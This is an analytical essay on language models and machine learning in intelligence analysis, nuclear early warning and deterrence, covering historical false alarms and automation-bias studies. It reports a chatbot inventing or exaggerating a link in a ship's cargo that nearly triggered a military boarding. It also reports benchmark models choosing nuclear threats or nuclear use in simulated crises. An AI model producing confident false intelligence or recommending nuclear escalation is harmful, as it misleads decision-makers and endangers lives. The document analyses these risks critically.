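Language models can now do much of the reading and writing that a programme like RYaN required. In a typical system, software retrieves relevant documents. A model then summarises them, draws a conclusion and drafts a report, which people review and circulate.

For retrieval, the software divides documents into passages and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers, or vector. It does the same with the analyst's question, then ranks the passages by their similarity to it:

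similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** and **b** are the vectors for the question and the passage. The model might receive only the 20 highest-ranked passages. If the analyst asks whether a missile brigade is preparing to deploy, passages about fuel, vehicles and cancelled leave will probably rank high. A report of influenza at the base could explain the cancelled leave, but might rank too low for the model to receive it. The wording of the question can therefore bias the evidence, much as reading documents "from the RYAN perspective" could.

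A claim can become stronger at each later step, as in this invented example:

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source report | A driver has heard that the brigade may cancel leave next week |
| Summary | The brigade has cancelled leave |
| Inference | The brigade is preparing to deploy |
| Draft report | Missile forces are raising their readiness (moderate confidence) |
| Another agency's report | Intelligence shows that missile forces are at higher readiness |

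The summary omits the driver's uncertainty, and the inference does not account for other reasons for cancelling leave. A model can also add a detail that appears in none of the documents, because it writes by predicting plausible text. The phrase "moderate confidence" may only imitate earlier reports. Human analysts make these mistakes too, but a model can produce a complete, well-written report in a minute, before anyone has had to think about the weak points in its argument.

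Even a low error rate matters in a long report. If a model distorts 1 percent of claims, a report with 40 claims has about a 33 percent chance of containing at least one distortion. A reviewer who spent three minutes checking each claim against its source would need two hours. Citations make this quicker, but a cited document can be real and support only a weaker claim. Reviewers may also trust a machine's answer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

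Once the report circulates, other analysts may cite it, and retrieval software may return it alongside the original source. Suppose the driver's remark should multiply the odds of a deployment by four. If a later analyst counts the remark, the first report and the other agency's report as three independent sources, the odds rise 64-fold. An initial 1 percent chance of deployment would then appear to rise to about 39 percent instead of about 4 percent. Agencies can limit this error by linking every claim to its original source and labelling machine-written reports so that retrieval software doesn't count them as new evidence.

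### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI. The report, which had circulated across the military, claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

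The Special Operations Command analyst had intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to rewrite the result in the format of an official report. That familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026).

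CNN had four anonymous sources. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. (The Jerusalem Post instead credits a Special Operations Command analyst with the discovery.)

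The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). There is no known official account of the incident. The other news stories repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

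CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. The published accounts do not explain the chatbot's mistake. It may have invented a connection or exaggerated a real one, since some pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses. Comparing the report with the manifest would probably have exposed an invented connection, but spotting an exaggerated one might have required a nuclear specialist.

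One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have ended with an embarrassing inspection. If CNN's sources are right, the case is good evidence that a chatbot's error can pass through the normal reporting system and set off a military operation.

Officials had time to find this error because the operation took time to prepare, and boarding the ship would have exposed it anyway. A false report that an adversary was preparing its missiles might be much harder to disprove.

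The Pentagon is making such tools widely available. Its January 2026 strategy aims to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian personnel. Schuler reports that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### The school in Minab

In late February 2026 a missile hit a school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times account of what went wrong. The American military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become an elementary school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was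 not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind them.

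AI's role in the school strike is disputed. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Decoder's account does not show that AI selected the school, and the failures it describes could have led to the strike without any AI. But more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days, and AI might have contributed indirectly if that pace left people less time to check old entries.

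Some targeting experts think more AI would prevent such errors, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging any conflict for a person to examine. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill posts. These views are compatible, because an automatic flag is useful only if someone has the time and training to investigate it.

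The ship report contained a false claim that nobody removed in time, while in Minab a correct observation never reached the people who needed it. A language model that could search only the official database would not have solved the problem in Minab. It would have found an entry for a naval facility and probably repeated it as fact in a summary. With access to the 2019 note, it could have pointed out that the note conflicted with the database.

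### What tests of language models measure

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how eight language models behave in imaginary nuclear crises, using 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the country that the model was advising and the wording of the scenario, and gave every version to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

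In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The Chinese models ERNIE and GLM chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent and 23 percent of their answers, respectively. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Google's Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other, in 1.9 percent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

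In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side comply, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 percent with one.

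These experiments provide little evidence about how well a model would analyse warning intelligence. They mainly tested which action a model would choose after reading a description of a crisis. A warning analyst has to work out whether the description is true, using reports that may be false, outdated or copied from one another. Jensen's scenarios have no correct answers, so the results can't be used to calculate an error rate. Predicting an opponent's move in Payne's games is closer to the analyst's job, but the opponent was another language model in an invented world, so success might not carry over to predicting a real government's actions.

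The consistency results are more useful. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the order shouldn't affect a sound judgement. An analyst who asks a model once could therefore mistake one of several possible answers for the only one it would give. Asking several times would reveal the variation with little effort, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

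A better test for intelligence work would give models a file of reports with known errors, duplicates and omissions, then count how many of these flaws they found and how many false claims they added. The cases would have to be invented or still secret, because a model's training data may include accounts of famous crises and how they ended.

The same problem affects contractors' claims that their software can forecast wars or troop movements. Suppose a company announces that its model gave an 80 percent chance of an invasion four months before it happened. That is impressive if the model gave similar warnings ten times and eight invasions followed, but not if only one did. A buyer can't verify the company's record without seeing every forecast it made, with evidence that it recorded them before the events. Even a successful forecast of a conventional invasion would be little evidence that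 the model could forecast a nuclear attack, for which there is no comparable record of past cases.

### The case for using language models

Language models can read far more than an intelligence agency's staff. If an agency received 10,000 reports a day and an analyst needed three minutes for each, reading them all would take more than 60 analysts working eight-hour days. A model could sort them within hours and direct analysts to the most relevant ones. This could help revive the daily tracking of nuclear forces that faded after the Cold War.

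Wider searches could also connect information held by different agencies. The FBI noticed in 1982 that Soviet spies were collecting more American military plans, and in 1983 and 1984 that Czechoslovak intelligence was looking harder for signs of war. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the wider intelligence community never included this information in its analysis. Software that searched across agencies might have linked these reports to other evidence of Soviet fear, if security rules had allowed it access.

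Machine translation would let analysts follow local newspapers, technical journals and intercepted messages they must now leave unread. The translation needs checking when a judgement depends on a particular phrase. Readers can read too much into even a careful human translation. For example, Wolf's note on RYaN calls "clear-headedness" a requirement for the programme's success, and Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, takes this as a hint that the Stasi and KGB were worried about a lack of it.

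Models could also help analysts question shared assumptions. In May and August 1984, American intelligence estimates stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The advisory board later concluded that the evidence had not justified such certainty, and that analysts had explained away facts that did not fit. It recommended setting out each major interpretation in full. In this case, Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda, using the threat of war in a power struggle, or truly afraid of an attack.

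The board wanted analysts to estimate both the probability of each interpretation and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they thought propaganda 80 percent likely and real fear 20 percent likely, but judged that wrongly dismissing real fear would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly dismissing propaganda. Dismissing fear would then carry five times the expected harm, even though fear was the less likely explanation.

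A language model could draft the best case for each interpretation in minutes and list the reports that contradict the favoured one. It lacks an analyst's incentives to protect a career or please a superior, though developers may have trained it to agree with its users. It can also write a persuasive case for an interpretation that has almost no evidence, so analysts would still have to judge the probabilities themselves. If every agency used the same model, their reports might agree because they shared its mistakes. Using models from different developers would only partly reduce that risk, because those models are trained on much of the same public text.

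## How people check a machine's warning

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they had time to look at the intelligence again, but a missile-warning crew has only minutes. Even so, people have caught every publicly known false alarm of a nuclear attack before anyone launched a weapon, and governments rely on that record when they promise to keep humans in control. The crews spotted those errors from particular clues, and machine learning could add or remove such clues.

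### Five false alarms

| Alarm | Where the error entered | What exposed it | Likely effect of a learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, 1960 | Software misread an echo from the Moon | Nothing else pointed to an attack | None |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated data entered the live system | The sensors themselves showed no missiles | Harmful |
| NORAD, 1980 | A faulty chip altered outgoing messages | The sensors were quiet and the numbers made no sense | Little or none |
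| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on cloud resembled missile exhaust | An officer doubted that an attack would be so small | Helpful, with the right training data |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A launch notice never reached the radar crew | The rocket flew away from Russia | Possibly harmful |

In October 1960, the new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the report to echoes from the Moon. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. If the software matches the echo to a recent pulse, it calculates a much shorter distance, one at which a missile could be. Staff soon dismissed the report. According to a common account, one reason was that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the time. A learned classifier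 would have had no Moon echoes in its training data and could easily have made the same mistake. A simple rule that checks the Moon's position prevents this error.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a huge Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live display. The Archive says press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape distorted what happened. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

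A classifier reading the same data would probably have made this alarm worse. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the displays showed the unmistakable signatures of an all-out attack. Programmers had designed the simulation to look like one. A classifier trained largely on simulated attacks should recognise a simulated attack especially well, so it could have given this alarm a very high score even though the satellites detected nothing.

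The 1980 fault arose after the analysis was finished. NORAD continuously sent test messages to other command posts in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more, and how bomber crews started their engines.

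Officers disbelieved the data within minutes because the sensors reported no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A classifier at NORAD would have received clean data and had nothing to flag, while one at the receiving end might have flagged the odd numbers slightly sooner than the officers did. Engineers reproduced the error on 6 June, but NORAD later told the Pentagon it could not get the chip to fail again. NORAD changed the format of the test message and added software to check that each outgoing message matched the original. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO said it expected these changes to prevent a repeat of the fault. GAO later testified that NORAD's system was still reporting false events.

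The Soviet alarm of September 1983 is the best argument for using machine learning in early warning. By the usual account, a new satellite system reported sunlight reflected off high cloud as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and ground radars did not confirm the launch. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite the incident as a warning about immature and poorly tested automation. The system misclassified infrared data, and a model trained on many such reflections might have rejected this one. But the system had been in service for only about a year, so its archive may have held few examples. Petrov later recalled that the computer had given the alarm its highest reliability rating, and a learned model can also assign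 high confidence to a false alarm. Petrov's own reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if it had involved only a few missiles.

In January 1995 a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It flew like a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alert went as far as President Yeltsin before tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. A classifier with no category for large research rockets might have labelled it a submarine missile with high confidence. A search for a matching launch notice would have been more useful, and an ordinary database could do that.

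Famous alarms are not typical of a warning centre's daily work. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences on unthreatening detections and changes to the sensors in the eighteen months to June 1980, about seven a day. Officers held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events went on to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final conference that includes the president. A classifier could remove much of the routine work, because most of it begins with natural events that recur often enough to supply training data. Crews would then get less practice at judging doubtful alarms.

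### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong answer. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

Deferring to a machine and rejecting its output have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews' established practice was to defer to the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that the ship's combat system had identified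 the aircraft correctly but the crew rejected its output.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

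Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants had got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to welcome a second opinion.

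Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. This is the best direct evidence so far that military trainees can resist a machine's errors. Training may not fully explain the difference, because the cadets volunteered and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

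The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44 percent of rounds, which should give about 519 trials. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to reject.

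Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, came closer to the conditions of a control room. They put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant and divided them into four groups:

- a group with basic alarms and paper procedures
- a group whose software also filtered out less important alarms
- a group with the filter and on-screen procedures
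- a group with all of this and an AI tool that detected faults early and suggested what to do

In two simpler emergencies, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures. In the third, operators had to keep an overheating reactor under control for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The AI group acknowledged more of these alarms but was not measurably better at preventing the fault from getting worse. Filtering the alarms, a much simpler aid, did reduce the error rate in that emergency. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. The researchers also ran dozens of comparisons, so one or two of the apparent differences may be due to chance.

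None of these experiments tested warning staff. The aircraft task had the time pressure of a warning centre, but participants worked alone and nothing depended on their answers. The plant simulation had live screens and competing alarms, but the faults were always real, so operators had to decide only how to respond, not whether to believe the alarm. About half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, whereas every alarm of an attack on the homeland in a missile-warning centre has been false, so a crew could be right for an entire career by rejecting them all. Such a crew might be slow to accept a correct warning in peacetime, then too quick to accept a false one in a crisis.

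A reliable machine can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If this holds for warning crews, they could become less likely to catch a track filter's remaining errors as the filter improves. Neither aircraft experiment measured errors of omission, the main danger when a filter removes tracks before anyone sees them.

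### Safeguards in the minutes available

On Blair's schedule, warning teams have about three minutes to reach their first judgement. The 1979 alarm took six minutes to resolve. A missile launched from a submarine could leave even less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, to report a missile launched off Oregon. Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Hart and Goldwater trace the October alarm to a radar that had detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

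A crew can read a confidence score in seconds but has no quick way to tell whether it is reliable. In the West Point experiment, for example, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, though Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of good judgement. Scores are safer for sorting routine events than for judging an attack, because engineers can check them against routine events.

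Showing crews the source data has a better record. Officers found that both NORAD alarms were false by comparing the processed warning with the sensor data. After the 1980 alarm, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to make this comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The check takes perhaps a minute if the data are already on a nearby screen. It can catch errors introduced after the sensor, such as a fusion program misreading good data. It would have helped less in 1983, when the sensor data themselves were misleading. Few people could interpret raw infrared frames within a minute, but a crew could more easily compare the learned model's label with that of older, rule-based software.

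An independent second team can catch errors that the first team overlooks, but only if both start at once. If each team needs 30 seconds to read the alarm and 60 to examine the data, and comparing conclusions takes another 60, they finish in two and a half minutes working in parallel, but need four if the second team waits for the first. The teams also need different software, since two teams that read the same score may simply accept it. And someone has to decide beforehand what happens when they disagree, because letting either team stop a warning makes a missed attack more likely.

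Training takes no time during an alarm. Crews could practise with a machine that sometimes reports a false attack and sometimes misses a real one, so that they have to reject some alarms and accept others. The 1979 alarm showed that these exercises must run on separate equipment. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before then but had not got the money, and it built an off-site test facility only afterwards. Hart and Goldwater saw "an air of confusion" after officers realised that the June 1980 data were false, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with similar errors. An attacker might create such errors deliberately, so exercises should sometimes follow a false alarm with a simulated attack.

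Commanders can also limit what a crew does before it has finished checking a warning. After June 1980, NORAD's commander had to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. Precautions such as starting a bomber's engines are easy to reverse, so this rule made mistakes less dangerous without requiring anyone to judge faster. The rule would not help a president who had to decide whether to launch missiles before an attack destroyed them.

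### What promises of human control cover

Nuclear-armed states have made several promises to keep people in control, and most public discussion concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France went further and promised to maintain human control and involvement for actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. *Blueprint for Action*, a statement from a 2024 international summit on military AI, used the same words. According to SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, including those three and Pakistan, but China did not.

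| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning software? |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Probably, through "informing" |
| *Blueprint for Action*, 2024 | The same actions | Probably, for the same reason |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | The actions that carry out a president's decision | Not explicitly |

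A missile warning informs a president's decision, so the 2022 promise should cover the software that produces it. But the promise does not say which steps are critical or what a person has to do at each one. An officer might approve every report that reaches a screen without ever seeing the tracks that software had filtered out, and the government could still say it had kept its promise.

The wording has also been hard to extend. The United States included it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but dropped it before opening the declaration to other countries that November. Consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

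None of the international statements is legally binding. The American act is law, but the relevant passage states a policy without setting technical requirements. When SIPRI published its paper in March 2025, it was unclear how the Trump administration would treat the understanding with China. General Cotton's Senate testimony that year shows that the broader American wording, which includes informing the president, outlasted the change of government, but not that the policy was still in force in late 2026.

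SIPRI argues that governments should specify how much human control each function needs, rather than rely on the phrase "human in the loop", and should limit the kind and extent of AI in nuclear systems. States have different procedures for authorising nuclear use, so the phrase can describe very different arrangements. A person may also rely too heavily on an AI system or distrust it too much, and either mistake could affect the response to a reported attack. Su and colleagues add that nuclear-armed states could begin by identifying the features of AI systems they find most destabilising.

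The most serious objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but nuclear-armed states are unlikely to let rivals examine their warning software, and an operator could change the code after an inspection. SIPRI acknowledges that existing verification methods, which rely on observable activity and physical evidence, do not suit AI well. It also concedes that states disagree about what counts as AI and that technical limits can quickly become outdated. A detailed agreement might attract fewer signatures than a vague one. China accepted the short statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not endorse the broader wording in *Blueprint for Action*.

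Strict limits could also keep out useful software. A ban on machine learning in early warning would rule out a filter that might delete a real missile's track, but also one that might have rejected the 1983 reflections. A rule about what the software may do would distinguish between these filters better. For example, it could allow a model to rank tracks but not hide them, and require crews to have the sensor data on screen. Rivals still could not verify such a rule, but a government could adopt it for its own systems, where its inspectors can read the code and watch the crews.

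## Effects on deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works if each side expects a first strike to bring unacceptable retaliation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines strategic stability as a situation in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first, so that any war would be deliberate. A simple calculation shows how AI could change that pressure. Let *F* be the damage a country expects if it strikes first, *S* the damage if its rival does, and *p* the chance that the rival is about to attack. Waiting costs *pS* on average, so a leader who cared only about limiting damage would strike first if

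*p* > *F* / *S*

If *S* is 100 and the rival could retaliate at almost full strength, *F* might be 90, and the leader would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming before striking first. If better surveillance let the country destroy most of the rival's weapons first, *F* might fall to 40, and a leader who was 41 percent sure would strike. Real leaders have many other reasons not to start a nuclear war, but the formula helps to separate the three main arguments about AI. Warning affects the estimate of *p*, surveillance affects *F*, and faster processing affects how long a leader has to think about either.

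Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks it is too early to test any of these arguments empirically. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for works published since 2022 and found a largely negative view of AI in nuclear systems, excluding military writers and uses in arms control. His search gives a rough measure of commentators' opinions but doesn't show whether they are right.

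### The case for better warning

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning. With fewer false alarms, leaders would be less likely to overestimate the likelihood that they are under attack. Faster detection would give them more time to think, and a rival would have less hope of a successful surprise attack. Some Chinese scholars agree. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals don't trust each other. An academic at Dalian Maritime University made a similar case for early warning in 2022.

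This argument holds only if the software reduces false alarms without missing more attacks, and if people trust it about as much as it deserves. Horowitz thinks people are often overconfident in new technologies at first, then underrate them during a "trust gap", before expectations match performance. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better designs had matured. Horowitz expects experience to close the gap, but warning crews can gain that experience only from routine events.

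Rivals also need comparably reliable warning systems. Suppose two countries each have a 1 percent chance a year of a false alarm serious enough to reach their leaders. The chance that at least one of them has such an alarm is about 2 percent. If one country buys better software and cuts its risk to 0.1 percent, the combined risk falls only to about 1.1 percent, because its rival's risk is unchanged. Helping the rival improve its system would lower the combined risk further, but governments keep warning software secret. Horowitz suggests sharing technology that improves safety without improving military performance, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this.

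One-sided improvement can even make a rival more nervous, because early-warning data can also guide interceptors. In January 2025, President Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a large expansion of American air and missile defences (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Chinese planners might fear that the United States would strike first and then shoot down the few missiles that survived. They would then see better American tracking as lowering America's *F*.

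### From finding a launcher to destroying it

Surveillance threatens a second-strike force only if the attacker can act on the information. Acting on it against a mobile missile launcher takes several steps, and AI speeds up some of them much more than others.

| Step | How much AI could speed it up |
|---|---|
| Find a possible launcher | A lot: software can search in minutes images that would take analysts days |
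| Confirm what it is | Somewhat: software compares sensors quickly but may have to wait for the next satellite |
| Keep track of it | Somewhat: software can combine several feeds, but a sensor must have the launcher in view |
| Choose a weapon and plan the strike | A lot |
| Authorise the strike | A little: software can prepare options, but a leader has to choose |
| Deliver the weapon | Hardly at all |
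| Check that the launcher is destroyed | Somewhat: software still needs a new image |

Suppose the steps before firing take 20 minutes and a missile takes 30 more to arrive. By then, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 33 km of its last known position. If each warhead destroys launchers within 5 km, the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover that circle. If AI cut the first 20 minutes to two, the attacker would still need at least 19. With a weapon only ten minutes away, the same reduction would lower the minimum from 16 to three. AI therefore adds most to the threat when the attacker has weapons close by.

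A weapon that receives new coordinates in flight, or a drone that follows the launcher and then attacks it, could avoid this problem. Horowitz accepts that drones might watch launchers continuously and that algorithms could combine the data in near real time. But a drone would have to survive deep inside a defended country, and the attacker would have to keep its links to every weapon working while the defender jammed them.

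The attacker also has to destroy almost all the launchers at once, because any surviving crew could fire back. Suppose there are 50 launchers, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of success at each of three tasks: finding a launcher, keeping track of it and hitting it. The probability of destroying any given launcher would be 0.95³, or 86 percent, and about seven would survive on average. If the failures were independent, the chance of destroying all 50 would be less than one in 2,000. The failures might not be independent, however, because the attacker could miss many launchers hidden in one unnoticed tunnel, or locate all of them by breaking one code.

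Submarines are even harder to find. AI could help by recognising patterns in sonar data, and the US Office of Naval Research has collected ocean data to train software that tracks better than people do. British and Chinese missile submarines also have to pass through known narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even there, Horowitz argues, an attacker would need a huge number of sensors, and underwater drones have little power and struggle to communicate, which are physical limits that better algorithms do not remove.

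There is a good case that large, varied arsenals will survive, because some weapons are concealed or on submarines and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them. Chernavskikh and Palayer reach that conclusion, at least for the near term, in a 2025 analysis for SIPRI, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. They think smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Such a country might have few launchers outside tunnels at any time and no submarines safely at sea, leaving an attacker much less to find.

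### Chinese writing on American AI

In a review published in November 2026, New York Times correspondent Chris Buckley examined more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Chinese researchers warn AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two authors at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less".

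Noude (2026) adds in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* that other studies concern false data that AI could amplify and how AI could help Chinese missiles get past an enemy's defences. Noude also notes that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles.

The review is strong evidence that Chinese military researchers are worried, but weaker evidence that China's leaders are. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University did both tell the newspaper that Beijing takes the danger seriously. Researchers who study a threat have some reason to emphasise it. The Chinese researchers' fears may also come partly from American claims, since Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on the subject draws on Western writing.

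The fear that AI could weaken deterrence predates today's AI models. The 2018 Tsinghua report warned that AI could do this by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. It described Chinese and Russian concern that the United States would learn to track and lock on to mobile launchers. It suggested responding by attacking the enemy's sensors, fooling its software and deceiving it about where forces were. The report also recognised that such measures could make misjudgement more likely, and that leaders might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

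China is making its nuclear force harder to destroy. It has about 620 warheads, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate that Stanciuc cites, slightly more than the estimate of about 600 published in July in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). It has built some 320 silos and in July test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of this expansion. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size of the arsenal has followed leaders' views of their main adversary since the 1960s. Chernavskikh and Palayer think worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, is probably one factor among several. Fear of better searching does not explain the silos well, because satellites can find them without AI and they protect the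 force by giving an attacker more targets.

### Could an American decision take 90 seconds?

A 90-second decision to retaliate is not plausible under present American procedures. On Blair's schedule, the warning teams give their first judgement four minutes after launch, and radars can't confirm the attack until at least ten minutes after launch. Deciding in 90 seconds would mean giving up radar confirmation and leaving the president almost no time to think.

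The "traditional 15 to 30 minutes" is also close to a missile's flight time, a period that covers warning, deliberation and carrying out the order. The researchers may have compared this whole period with the time software needs for one part of it. AI might well match weapons to targets or draft options within 90 seconds.

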